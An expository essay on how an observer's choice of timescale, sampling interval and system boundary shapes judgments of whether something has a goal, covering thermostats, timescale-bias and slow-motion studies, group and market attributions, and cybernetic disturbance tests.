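# Judging whether a system has a goal when the verdict may depend on timescale and grain

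## What it means to ask whether a system has a goal

A system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about a particular outcome. People ascribe goals every day to a dog digging for a bone, a football team, or a company chasing a rival's customers. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists do so more carefully, but they don't agree with each other much more than other people do. The observer making the judgment may be a person, with or without instruments, or a program reading a log. Observers who watch the same system at different speeds, for different lengths of time or at different levels of detail can reach different conclusions, and it is often unclear whether any of them is wrong.

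The household thermostat is the standard example because its workings are well understood. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He grants that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, and admits that he defends them partly to provoke.

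Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. An observer who watches it for one second sees a switch that is either open or closed and probably doesn't move. An observer who watches for a whole winter's day sees the furnace run longer when the sun goes down and somebody leaves a window open, while the room stays within about a degree of 20. That observer could reasonably say that the thermostat is keeping the room at 20. A third observer, who considers the whole house and its occupant, notices that the occupant set the dial. On that view, the occupant wants a warm room and the thermostat is equipment for getting one. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) draws a similar line between artifacts and organisms: a user or designer assigns the thermostat its function, whereas the parts of an organism do work that keeps the organism, and therefore themselves, going.

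Even in a case as simple as the heating in McCarthy's own house, the verdict can depend on which system is judged. The house had thermostats upstairs, downstairs and on the hot-water reservoir. When the upstairs was once too hot, the question arose which thermostat had the mistaken belief. None of them did, because the fault was a stuck valve, which meant that a controller could not shut off the hot water. Someone who judged the whole heating system by its results might have said that it aimed at an overheated upstairs, or at nothing, while someone who judged only the controller would have found that it aimed at the right temperature and failed to reach it.

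### What the definition leaves out

This definition is deliberately loose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives roughly the same one: a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing qualifies. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, does not qualify if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does if its builders count one category double, because that gives it a preference that did not come from the data.

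Saying that a system has a goal implies very little about whether it has an inner life. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we can predict a thermostat's behavior well by saying it will switch on the heating when it finds the room too cold, without any evidence that it has experiences. Having a goal is also separate from being intelligent, since a system may know a great deal and prefer nothing, and from being successful. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does at a task with how well it could have done if it had used its abilities fully, so a model can get the highest score for goal-directedness on a task it does not fully solve. Similarly, a thermostat wired to an undersized furnace is doing all it can if it keeps the heat on throughout a night when the room falls to 16 degrees.

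Having a goal also does not make a system, such as a thermostat, responsible for what it does. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some writers take the word "agent" from software engineering, in a sense so weak that questions of rights and responsibility do not arise.

Of the words related to "goal", "agency" is the most likely to cause confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry distinguishes a very broad sense, in which anything that brings about a change is an agent, from the usual narrow sense, the performance of intentional actions. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose an intermediate definition, under which an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think bacteria meet this definition. A thermostat doesn't, because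 it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

López-Díaz and Gershenson object to looser definitions because, if an observer may declare agency wherever there is a preferred state, the concept can no longer separate norms that a system generates for itself from functions that somebody else imposed on it. Flames and hurricanes would then count as agents along with cells. This objection seems right for agency. For goal-directedness, however, a loose definition is useful because it lets us ask whether a market is steering toward some outcome without first settling whether markets sustain themselves as organisms do. But the definition by itself excludes very little, so we have to rely on the tests to rule systems out.

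### Timescale and grain

The timescale of a judgment includes the sampling interval and the observation window, which are easy to confuse. The sampling interval is the time between observations. Someone who reads the thermometer every day at noon never sees the furnace cycle on and off. The observation window is the total time spent observing. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, notes that a single trip does not show that a car is self-driving; the observer has to see it arrive from many starting points and through varying traffic, which takes time. A year of weekly readings has a long observation window, but its sampling interval is too long to track anything that happens overnight.

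The horizon of a supposed goal is how far ahead the observer thinks the system takes consequences into account, not how long the observer watches it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. A mouse that would may run exactly the same path today as one that would not.

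Grain is how finely the observer describes the system, its behavior and its supposed goal. Choosing a grain includes choosing a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lets gas molecules pass between two chambers in one direction only. If the system excludes the demon, the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking into the left-hand chamber. That appearance goes away when the system includes the demon and its memory of where each molecule came from.

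The observer also has to choose which variables, or quantities, to record. A record of room temperature alone is a nearly level line, and a record of the furnace alone shows bursts of activity with no evident purpose. Coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed record with a summary such as a total or an average, can also mislead. A daily average of 20 degrees would not show that the room swung between 10 and 30.

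The same behavior can also fit more than one description of a goal. As Rajcic and Søgaard point out, a tennis player may aim to win or to win by a certain margin, and a lopsided victory fits both. This problem is acute for the thermostat. Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers* that the same control mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He suggests that, strictly, we should credit it only with the belief that some A is too F, which doesn't mention rooms or heat. We can say "it wants the room warmer" only because the mechanism is connected to a sensor and a boiler.

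A frame is the full set of choices under which an observer gives a verdict: the boundary, variables, timescale and candidate goals. The term follows *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). The paper holds that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it senses. It argues that an observer cannot apply any of these conditions without first making some choice. The paper's frame does not list timescale separately, but it should, because the other choices do not determine the timescale. Suppose Samengo's demon worked only from Monday to Friday. "The gas wants to shrink" would then be an excellent model for someone who watched only on those days and a poor one for someone who kept watching through the weekend.

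### Three kinds of dependence on the observer

When two observers disagree about whether a system has a goal, there are three quite different things that may have happened.

One of them may be biased. People readily attribute desires and intentions to moving things, even animated objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes, citing a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel. A judgment shows bias if it changes when the evidence hasn't. For example, a full day's record of the heated room could be played back at several speeds, with every reading included. If people see a purpose at one speed and a mere mechanism at another, and had time to take in the same readings at both, the playback speed has changed their judgment without giving them any new information about the room.

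Two observers may also disagree because one of them has missed evidence. In that case there is a fact about the system, but some ways of watching can't reveal it, such as watching for only one second or watching without intervening. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer can describe as having the goal of setting the room to 20. A working thermostat with its dial at 20 may look no different. An observer who turns both dials to 23 can tell them apart, because only the working thermostat will then set the room to 23.

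We can tell that a disagreement comes from missed evidence if it disappears once the badly placed observer has a longer record, a shorter sampling interval or permission to turn the dial. The better-placed observer can also explain why the other went wrong. More detail does not always help, though. McCarthy warns that a useful concept such as deliberate action can seem to vanish if one examines it too closely. Dennett makes a similar point with imaginary Martians who predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, but fail to notice that many other movements would have placed the same order.

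The last possibility is that there is no fact to find until somebody chooses a frame. A suitcase on the luggage rack of a moving train is at rest relative to the passengers and moving relative to people on the platform, and examining the suitcase more closely would not show who is right. The sign that goals work this way would be that two observers disagree about whether a system has a goal, even though they share all the data, have made no errors and predict equally well. No further experiment could settle their disagreement, but each would accept the other's verdict on adopting the other's frame.

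Abel and colleagues think that agency in general is like this. Part of their case is the known result that any behavior is consistent with a goal that assigns zero reward to every outcome. Behavior alone therefore never singles out one goal, and the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively because any measurement is of how well a system fits the observer's model of it.

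It is unclear how far this relativity extends. Some of it is trivial, since "the thermostat has no goal" and "the thermostat together with its owner has one" are claims about different systems and could both be true. Abel and colleagues anticipate this point and rest their case on the other conditions as well. A more serious reply is that needing a principle does not make all principles equally good. On Dennett's view, an observer is free to choose whether to treat a system as having beliefs and desires, but it is an objective matter how well that treatment predicts, and whether two interpretations predict equally well.

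McCarthy expects that two different goals will rarely fit a system equally well. He compares the task to solving a cryptogram, where one can rarely prove that a solution is unique, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. A thermostat, with one input, one output and a handful of states, is like a very short message. Many goals fit it, so as an example it probably exaggerates how often the frame alone decides the verdict. An animal provides far more behavior to explain. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes one that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory cues, with no single chemical explanation that covers just those behaviors.

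A dispute can look like frame-dependence when it is really due to a shortage of evidence. Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse seem to be of this sort. For example, offering the mouse bread provides some evidence about whether it was after cheese or only after food. But no experiment can settle how badly a mouse must want cheese before it counts as wanting cheese, so somebody has to draw the line. It makes sense to rule out bias first, then collect more data, and appeal to the frame only when more data no longer helps.

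### The tests, and the systems that need them

Researchers have three main ways of checking whether a system has a goal. In the disturbance test, which grew out of the study of feedback, the observer pushes a system off course to see whether it returns to the same outcome. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, the observer predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A goal score measures how much better a goal hypothesis predicts behavior than random choice does, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). For all three, the observer must first choose the system's boundary and how long to watch.

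The choice of timescale and grain hardly matters for a dog, which moves at something like human speed, has a skin for a boundary, and pursues things that people can recognize as worth having. Other systems lack one or more of these features. Dennett advises growers in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. That is a sensible way to talk about apple trees, but the caution shows only over one or more seasons, not in an afternoon. Companies and markets have no skin to mark their boundaries, and philosophers still dispute whether a group that acts together has any agency beyond that of its members.

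It is also unclear where the boundary of an AI system lies, and the answer matters more. Rajcic and Søgaard describe watching for goals that might otherwise go undetected as a key aim of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed, but that a program around it can put it to goal-directed use by stating a goal in the text the model receives at each step. Someone who inspected only the model could correctly report that it had no goal and miss the goal that the combined system was pursuing. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett and AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a given system an agent, based on the information available, instead of asking whether such systems "are agents".

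Very fast systems are also harder to judge because they can do a great deal between one human observation and the next. How much harder depends on what the system is doing. A commenter on the forum post *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps* doubts that a ten-million-fold advantage in processing speed brings an equal advantage in capability, since even a superintelligent AI may have to work through physical processes that take human-scale time. Where a system depends on such processes, people may be able to watch the effects of its actions unfold, even if the steps that led to them happen too fast to follow.

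## How speed and distance sway people's unaided judgment

Most people who conclude that something has a goal do so because it moves as though it wants something, without testing whether it does. Viewers in Heider and Simmel's 1944 study did this with plain geometric shapes. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) point out that the shapes moved at a human pace. They suspected that people see less of a mind in things that move much faster or slower than people do, a tendency they call timescale bias.

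### Four studies of speed

Morewedge and colleagues first asked 240 students and passers-by about 22 familiar targets, including humans, dogs, sloths, hummingbirds, vines and rocks. Each participant rated ten or eleven of them, marking one line for how fast the target moves and another for how much it appears to have a mind. The further a target's speed was from the speed a participant had given humans, the less mind that participant tended to see in it, with average correlations of -.44, -.50 and -.63 in the three samples. Rocks and plants probably account for part of this, because they barely move and hardly anyone credits them with a mind. But the pattern also held among the 17 nonhuman animals alone. A curve that rises toward human speed and then falls explained 37 percent of the variation in their mind ratings, compared with 6 percent for a straight line. The animals' brain weight did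 not predict the ratings.

People know more about dogs and hummingbirds than their speed, so the researchers next used targets that nobody had seen before. They showed 63 students nine short films of robots, of toy figures such as a plastic Godzilla, and of a rectangle that seemed to follow a circle. Each student saw three films at roughly the tempo of human walking, three much slower and three much faster. The students rated the targets as having the most mind when they moved at human tempo and the least when they moved fastest. Speed accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = .15).

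However, the fast films lasted three seconds on average and the slow ones 88 seconds. Someone watching a robot find its way through a furnished apartment in three seconds may miss things. The fast films are therefore doubtful evidence of bias, even though Morewedge and colleagues report that viewers could recognize every action at every speed.

For the third study, the researchers filmed real people walking down a city street and did not alter the playback. Each of the 49 students first saw a walker moving at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 meters per second; the middle speed is the average for a city of that size. Students then rated two more walkers, at about the other two speeds. Walkers at normal speed again got the highest ratings. Eta squared was .26 when comparing each student's ratings of all three walkers, and .18 when counting only the first walker, whom students had nobody to compare with.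 The slow walkers got the lowest ratings, and too little viewing time can't explain this, because students watched them for about 31 seconds and the fast walkers for only seven.

The last study has the best design. A purple blob oozes down a street for 35 seconds, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle, while animated people walk a dog, jog and smoke in the background. All 94 students saw the blob do the same things at the same speed, but the background people moved at the blob's pace in one version, at a third of that speed in another, and 3.3 times as fast in the third. Students saw the most mind in the blob when the people moved at its pace. This looks like bias in the strict sense, because nothing about the blob had changed. But the result is the weakest of the four. Eta squared was .04, and the statistical test falls right at the conventional threshold for significance. With 94 people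 divided among three films, an effect of that size could easily be due to chance.

These studies also provide only indirect evidence that speed affects whether people see a goal. Their direct evidence is that it affects a general impression of mind. In the studies of the robots and the blob, the score for "mind" is an average of four ratings: how conscious the target seemed, how intentional its behavior was, how much it thought about what it was doing, and how intelligent it was. The students who watched the walkers rated competence, intelligence, smartness and having a mind, but not intention. People can see a goal without seeing much intelligence. For example, someone who watches a turtle cross a lawn toward a lettuce may think it a dim animal and still have no doubt about what it wants.

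Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the bias may once have been useful, because there is little point in working out what something wants if it is too fast to catch or avoid, or so slow that anyone can get out of its way. They also think that people use themselves as the standard for what a mind is like, which reinforces the bias. Either explanation would cover a plant, which might seem to want sunlight only when seen in a time-lapse film. Neither explains much about how people judge a trading program or a chatbot, which does not visibly move. It would be a guess that a delay before a reply affects people's judgment the way walking speed does.

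### Seeing a mind or liking a walker

The ratings in these studies were nearly all of desirable traits, such as intelligence and competence. A simpler explanation is that people may just like pedestrians who walk at a normal speed and so rate them well on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) saw that undesirable traits could separate the two explanations (Preston also co-wrote the original paper). It takes a mind to scheme or deceive. If people see more mind in someone who walks at average speed, they should think that person more capable of scheming, but if they only like the person more, they should think them less capable of it.

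The researchers showed 96 students street films from the earlier research, with walkers moving at about one, three and five miles per hour, and asked them to rate each walker from 1 to 7 on sixteen traits. Students rated the average-speed walkers higher on desirable traits (4.59, against 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones) and lower on undesirable traits (3.92, against 4.21 and 4.46). A pilot with 51 students and a different list of traits had found the same overall pattern. In the main study, the students' general feeling about each walker accounted for 63 percent of the link between unusual speed and undesirable traits, but only 22 percent of the link with desirable ones. How much students liked a walker therefore explains part of the effect of speed, but perhaps not all of it.

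The ratings of individual traits are more uneven than the averages:

| Trait | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious (pilot) | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Planning (pilot) | 4.12 | 4.98 | 4.59 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |
| Patient | 5.07 | 4.69 | 3.02 |

Planning and scheming are the traits here that come closest to having a goal. Average-speed walkers got the highest ratings for planning and the lowest for scheming, which is what a halo effect would produce. But speed made almost no difference to how conscious or clever a walker seemed. Some of the other differences may not be bias. Students thought the fast walkers much less patient, and someone who hurries down a crowded street may well be impatient.

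Hernandez and colleagues studied only human walkers, and they caution that their explanation may not extend to animals or animations. People may also feel more warmly toward a robot that moves at a comfortable speed, but that would need testing.

The effect may also require speeds that look odd. Zhuzha (2011), in *Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis at Union College, used walkers whose slow, medium and fast speeds were all within the normal human range, and found no timescale bias. Participants did see more mind in the walkers they liked and in those they thought similar to themselves, which fits the halo explanation. I would not put much weight on a single student project, which could easily have missed a small effect. But it raises the possibility that someone walking at half the normal pace seems strange, and that this strangeness causes the bias.

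### Slow-motion replays

Slowing the action in a video replay seems to have the opposite effect. A jury convicted John Lewis of fatally shooting a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop in 2007. On appeal, his attorney argued that repeated slow-motion footage had made a reflex look like a decision. The court rejected the argument, but Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) describes research by Caruso, Burns and Converse that supports it. They showed people footage of a robbery that ended in a shooting. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had acted intentionally. They also felt he had more time to assess the situation, rating this 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 55 among people who saw it at regular speed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*.

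Caruso and his colleagues used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve. At regular speed, 39 of the juries would have voted unanimously to convict, compared with 150 in slow motion. The effect on individual viewers is smaller, because requiring unanimity magnifies small differences. If the simulated jurors decided independently, 39 juries in 1,000 corresponds to about 76 percent of individual viewers seeing intent, and 150 to about 85 percent, which is still a worrying difference for a defendant.

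A viewer who knows the playback speed could in principle correct for it, since sixteen seconds of film at quarter speed show four seconds of action. *Time and video speed perception* (2025) treats it as an open question whether people do any such calculation, even unconsciously. Knowing the real duration doesn't seem to be enough. When Caruso and his colleagues told viewers how much time had really passed, the effect shrank but did not go away. Letting people see both speeds helped only a little, according to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*.

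Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) examined this more closely in *Slow motion bias*, fixing their design and main analysis in advance. Forty people rated four basketball fouls at full, half and quarter speed. They saw more intent at quarter speed than at full speed, but half speed made no measurable difference. Extending the sample to 102 people produced the same pattern, with a smaller effect. Some participants saw the playback speed stamped on the film. In the larger sample, they gave lower ratings of intent overall, but their ratings rose just as much as other people's when the film slowed down. Viewers rated intent higher when they felt the player had had more time to plan, but their ratings had no clear relation to their estimates of the foul's length in seconds. Apparently someone can know that a foul was very brief and still feel that the player had plenty of time.

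Experts may be less susceptible. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, had 80 elite English football officials judge 60 incidents. The officials called the contact deliberate in 53.8 percent of cases in slow motion, not significantly different from 56.3 percent in real time. Slow motion made them more severe about incidents that the on-field referee had given a red card, and more lenient about yellow-card incidents. But every clip lasted six seconds, so the slow clips showed only a quarter as much of the action. In an ordinary slow-motion replay the same action takes longer to watch, and that may create the feeling that the player had time to think. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018) found that slow motion raised the odds of referees choosing a more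 severe card, most clearly for high-impact tackles. The evidence is more consistent among untrained viewers. *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias* (2024), with 300 participants and five playback speeds, found that judgments of criminal intent varied with speed and with what people had been told about the act.

None of these studies can show which speed gives the right answer, because nobody has an independent record of what the player or the gunman intended, as Hüttner and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants also spotted more of the fouls in slow motion. A slow replay can therefore both reveal evidence that viewers would otherwise have missed and bias their judgment.

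A slow walker seems to have less of a mind, while a gunman shown in slow motion seems to have more intent. One difference is that the walker really is slow, while the gunman moved fast and only seems to have had time to think. People are also judging different things, mind in one case and intent to harm in the other. Intent to harm is undesirable, so a halo effect favoring normal speed would lead people to see more of it in anyone who moves at an unusual speed. No simple rule such as "slower looks more purposeful" covers both cases.

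### Groups, their members and markets

An observer can look at a company as one thing or as several thousand people, and the choice affects where the observer sees intentions. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, Waytz and Young (2011) found that the more mind people ascribe to a group, the less they ascribe to its members, and vice versa. By "mind" they mean the ability to think, intend or plan (Kellogg School of Management, 2011), so their result bears on goals more directly than ratings of consciousness do. Waytz and Young think the trade-off can help explain how people justify hostility toward large collectives.

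Whether or not groups really have goals of their own, seeing more intention in a group doesn't require seeing less in its members. An orchestra can plan a tour while each violinist plans a career. People who see less intention in the violinists because they have just been thinking about the orchestra are making a mistake. But a correlation across different groups need not be a mistake. Soldiers on parade leave most decisions to somebody else, so people may be right to ascribe more of the planning to the regiment than to the private.

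Changing the wording is a better test because it adds no information about the group. *The paradox of group mind* proposes that "a group of people" may seem to have little mind while "people in a group" seem to have more, depending on whether the listener thinks of the whole or the individuals. It also cites an earlier finding that people readily accept that a corporation intends to release a product in January, but find it much stranger to hear that the corporation is experiencing great joy. People evidently can see a company as having a goal without imagining that it has feelings.

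Markets are a more extreme case, because most people see only a line on a chart that summarizes a great many trades. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, studied how commentators describe such lines. Agent metaphors describe the market as moving by its own will, as when it "climbs" or "jumps", while object metaphors describe it as moved by outside forces, like a rock. In end-of-day commentary on CNBC, agent metaphors were more common on days when prices rose than on days when they fell, especially if the rise was steady. The pattern held in both bull and bear markets, and again in a laboratory experiment in which participants acted as commentators. Morris has suggested that this is because something moving uphill is probably alive, whereas something moving downhill could be either an animal or a rock.

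Readers who saw price trends described in agent metaphors were also more inclined to expect the trend to continue than readers who saw object metaphors or plain descriptions. Expecting this because of the metaphor makes sense only if the market is pursuing a goal.

The direction of a line on a chart has little to do with purpose. If the price of a euro in dollars climbs all day, the price of a dollar in euros falls all day, though the trades are the same. How steady the line looks also depends partly on the observer's choice of sampling interval. A chart with one point per hour usually looks smoother than one with a point per second, so a longer interval might make a market look more purposeful. This is a conjecture, because Morris and colleagues' archival studies compared different days rather than different ways of charting the same day, but it would be easy to test.

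### Checking an impression

Someone judging an unfamiliar system can easily check a first impression by playing a recording, if there is one, at several speeds, including one that brings the movement close to human pace. Different people should see the different speeds, because seeing the other speeds does not fully cancel the effect of slow motion. The viewers should say what they think the system is trying to bring about and why, because if they are asked whether it "has a mind", they may report how much they like it.

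Observers should also measure an object's speed instead of estimating it. In *Speed Overestimation of the Moving Away Object in the Intentional Reaction Causal Effect*, Parovel and Guidi (2020) found that people overestimate a small square's speed by up to 10 percent when it appears to be fleeing from another square. An observer who cites how fast an object seemed to flee as evidence of purpose may be reasoning in a circle, because the impression of purpose may have raised the speed estimate.

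The judge can check for the effect of zoom in the same way, by describing a company as a single actor and then as a list of people with jobs, or by turning a price chart upside down, and seeing whether the apparent goal is still there. If the goal appears in one version but not the other while viewers report the same events, that is bias. But a slower or closer view may also reveal a new event, such as a correction that took a tenth of a second, and that event belongs in the record.

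An impression that survives all of this can still be wrong. Heider and Simmel's shapes look purposeful to nearly everyone, but the experimenters chose how the shapes moved. To test whether one of the shapes had a goal, someone would have to put an obstacle in its way and see what it did next, which isn't possible with a film.

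## Testing whether a system corrects for disturbances

If someone pushes a dog away from its bone, the dog usually goes back to it. The disturbance test makes this kind of observation systematic, and much of the theory behind it came out of wartime gunnery. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They then joined Arturo Rosenblueth in asking what such machines have in common with animals. Their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

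### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object only through its input, meaning any outside event that changes it, and its output, meaning any change it makes in its surroundings. Because they ignore how the object works inside, they can classify a cat and a torpedo under the same scheme.

The scheme starts with behavior, defined as any change in an entity relative to its surroundings. Behavior is active if the entity supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, because the energy it controls stays outside it.

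Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its orderly behavior isn't purposeful because its hands don't move toward any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own right. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they keep the concept because they think purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. For example, someone who picks up a glass of water chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract.

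The next division depends on negative feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does. A simple homing torpedo could have a microphone on each side. When the target ship turns left, its propellers sound louder on the left, and the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound is equally loud on both sides. The present difference in loudness moves the rudder, so the future explosion does not have to act backward in time. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input instead of correcting an error.

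Some purposeful behavior is too fast to correct while it is happening. A snake's strike at a frog is probably over before a signal from the snake's eyes could change the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this purposeful behavior without feedback, though they also write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the two statements use "feedback" differently, since a signal from the frog sets off the strike but does not guide it afterward. An observer who watches a single strike sees no correction, but one who watches longer may see the snake miss, turn and strike again, correcting its aim between strikes.

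Finally, they separate feedback behavior that involves prediction from the kind that does not. An amoeba follows a source wherever it is now, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. An observer who expected the cat to head for the mouse's present position would wrongly conclude that it was off course.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized most of these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He pointed out that if behavior is any change with respect to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also objected that "correlation" is undefined. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence is correlated with the fence, because it has reached a definite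 position with respect to it. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. One of their examples, which *The Things We Do* quotes, is a car chasing a man. They saw no reason why the analysis of the car's behavior should depend on whether the driver is a person or a set of mechanical controls. According to Nahas, they also conceded that some passive behavior is purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel.

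The car is a good example, because the man would be right to run before finding out who or what was driving. But it doesn't fully answer Taylor. The car might be chasing the man or the phone in his pocket, and its pursuit looks the same either way until he throws the phone away. The compass needle is a weaker example, because if it has a purpose, it is hard to see why a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl does not. Taylor thought the reply had cleared up some points but not the fundamental ones. His own account of purpose relied on beliefs and desires, including tacit ones.

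### From feedback to persistence and plasticity

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define "directed" without mentioning signals. He proposed a condition called directive correlation, which an anti-aircraft gun illustrates. The aircraft's present position and speed determine where it will be in ten seconds and, through the gun's predictor, where the gun points. The gun is directed toward a hit if, had the aircraft been somewhere else within a certain range, the gun would have pointed somewhere else and still hit it. A single hit does not establish this, because it doesn't show what would have happened had the aircraft been elsewhere.

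Ernest Nagel's 1961 version concerns a system with several parts that affect whether it is in some state G. He called the system "directively organized" toward G if, whenever a change in one part would by itself take the system out of G, the other parts change to compensate, at least for changes within some range. For example, when an open window lets heat out of a room, the furnace burns longer. Nagel also required that the state of one part at a given moment not determine the states of the others at that moment. He meant this to exclude systems like pendulums, which also return to rest after being pushed. The heated room meets the requirement because no law of physics rules out a cold room with the furnace off.

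Biologists had noticed the same pattern in animals. One of E. S. Russell's rules for directive activity, quoted in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it." Later writers have mostly reduced these ideas to two features, persistence and plasticity. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, define persistence as the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile with its ball shows both, because it keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and gets away from the pile wherever it starts.

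### How to carry out the test

Persistence and plasticity can be checked with a fairly simple procedure:

1. Name the outcome variable, such as the temperature of a room, and say how close to the supposed target counts as reaching it. Do this before looking at the results, since some variable will nearly always turn out to have been steady.
2. Push the system off course, in both directions and by different amounts.
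3. Measure how far the variable moves, whether it comes back, and how long that takes.
4. Repeat the experiment from different starting points.
5. If possible, do it all again with the supposed control mechanism switched off.

Without the last step, the observer may mistake a system that changes slowly for one that corrects disturbances. Suppose opening a window cools a room by 6 degrees in an hour with the heating off, but by only 0.5 degrees with it on. The heating has then corrected 1 − 0.5/6, or about 92 percent, of the disturbance. In an old stone house, the temperature might fall by 0.5 degrees whether the heating is on or off. An observer who only watched the thermometer with the heating on could not tell the two rooms apart, but the same calculation gives zero for the stone house because its thick walls alone limited the cooling.

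It also helps to change whatever seems to set the target, such as the dial used to distinguish the working thermostat from the broken one, and then repeat the disturbances at the new setting.

### A marble, a river and a missile

The procedure gives less comfortable results for systems that nobody would ordinarily credit with a goal.

| Condition | Marble in a bowl | River reaching the sea | Guided missile |
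| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies its own energy | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Steers by a signal of its error | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Persistence | Passes, up to the rim | Passes for small obstacles | Passes, within its turning ability |
| Plasticity | Passes, anywhere in the bowl | Passes, anywhere in its basin | Passes, within range of its sensor |
| Independent parts that compensate (Nagel) | Fails | Fails | Passes |

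The marble has both persistence and plasticity. When pushed up the side of the bowl from any direction, it rolls back, overshoots a little and settles at the bottom. For small pushes, the force on it is roughly −kx − cv, where x is its distance from the bottom, v is its velocity, and k and c are constants that depend on the bowl and on friction. An engineer could put a motorized carriage on a flat track, with a sensor that measures its distance from the midpoint, and program the motor to apply the same force. If the two have the same inertia, their return curves will be identical, so an observer couldn't tell from pushing them and timing their returns which one uses negative feedback.

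Nagel's requirement of independence does distinguish the marble from the carriage. The marble's position on the slope determines the force on it at that moment, whereas the carriage can be well off center with no force on it if somebody has unplugged the sensor. But to discover this, the observer has to look inside the system, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to avoid. The answer can also depend on the sampling interval. In a record with ten readings per second, the motor's force may seem to depend directly on the carriage's position, as the force on the marble depends on the marble's position. A finer record would show the carriage moving first and the motor responding slightly later.

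The river shows a lot of plasticity, since rain that falls almost anywhere in its basin can end up at the same mouth. Its persistence is more limited. Water flows around a fallen log and backs up behind a low dam until it spills over, but if someone digs a channel from the river into a deep inland hollow, the water goes there and may never reach the sea. It also won't climb a low ridge with the sea just on the other side. A missile, by contrast, can briefly turn away from its target to make another approach.

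The missile meets every condition as long as it has fuel and its sensor can detect the target. If a heat-seeking missile turns away from an aircraft to follow a decoy flare, it has failed to hold its course toward the aircraft but has held its course toward the hottest thing in view. Which of these counts as its goal depends on whether the observer wants to know what the designers intended or what the missile will do next.

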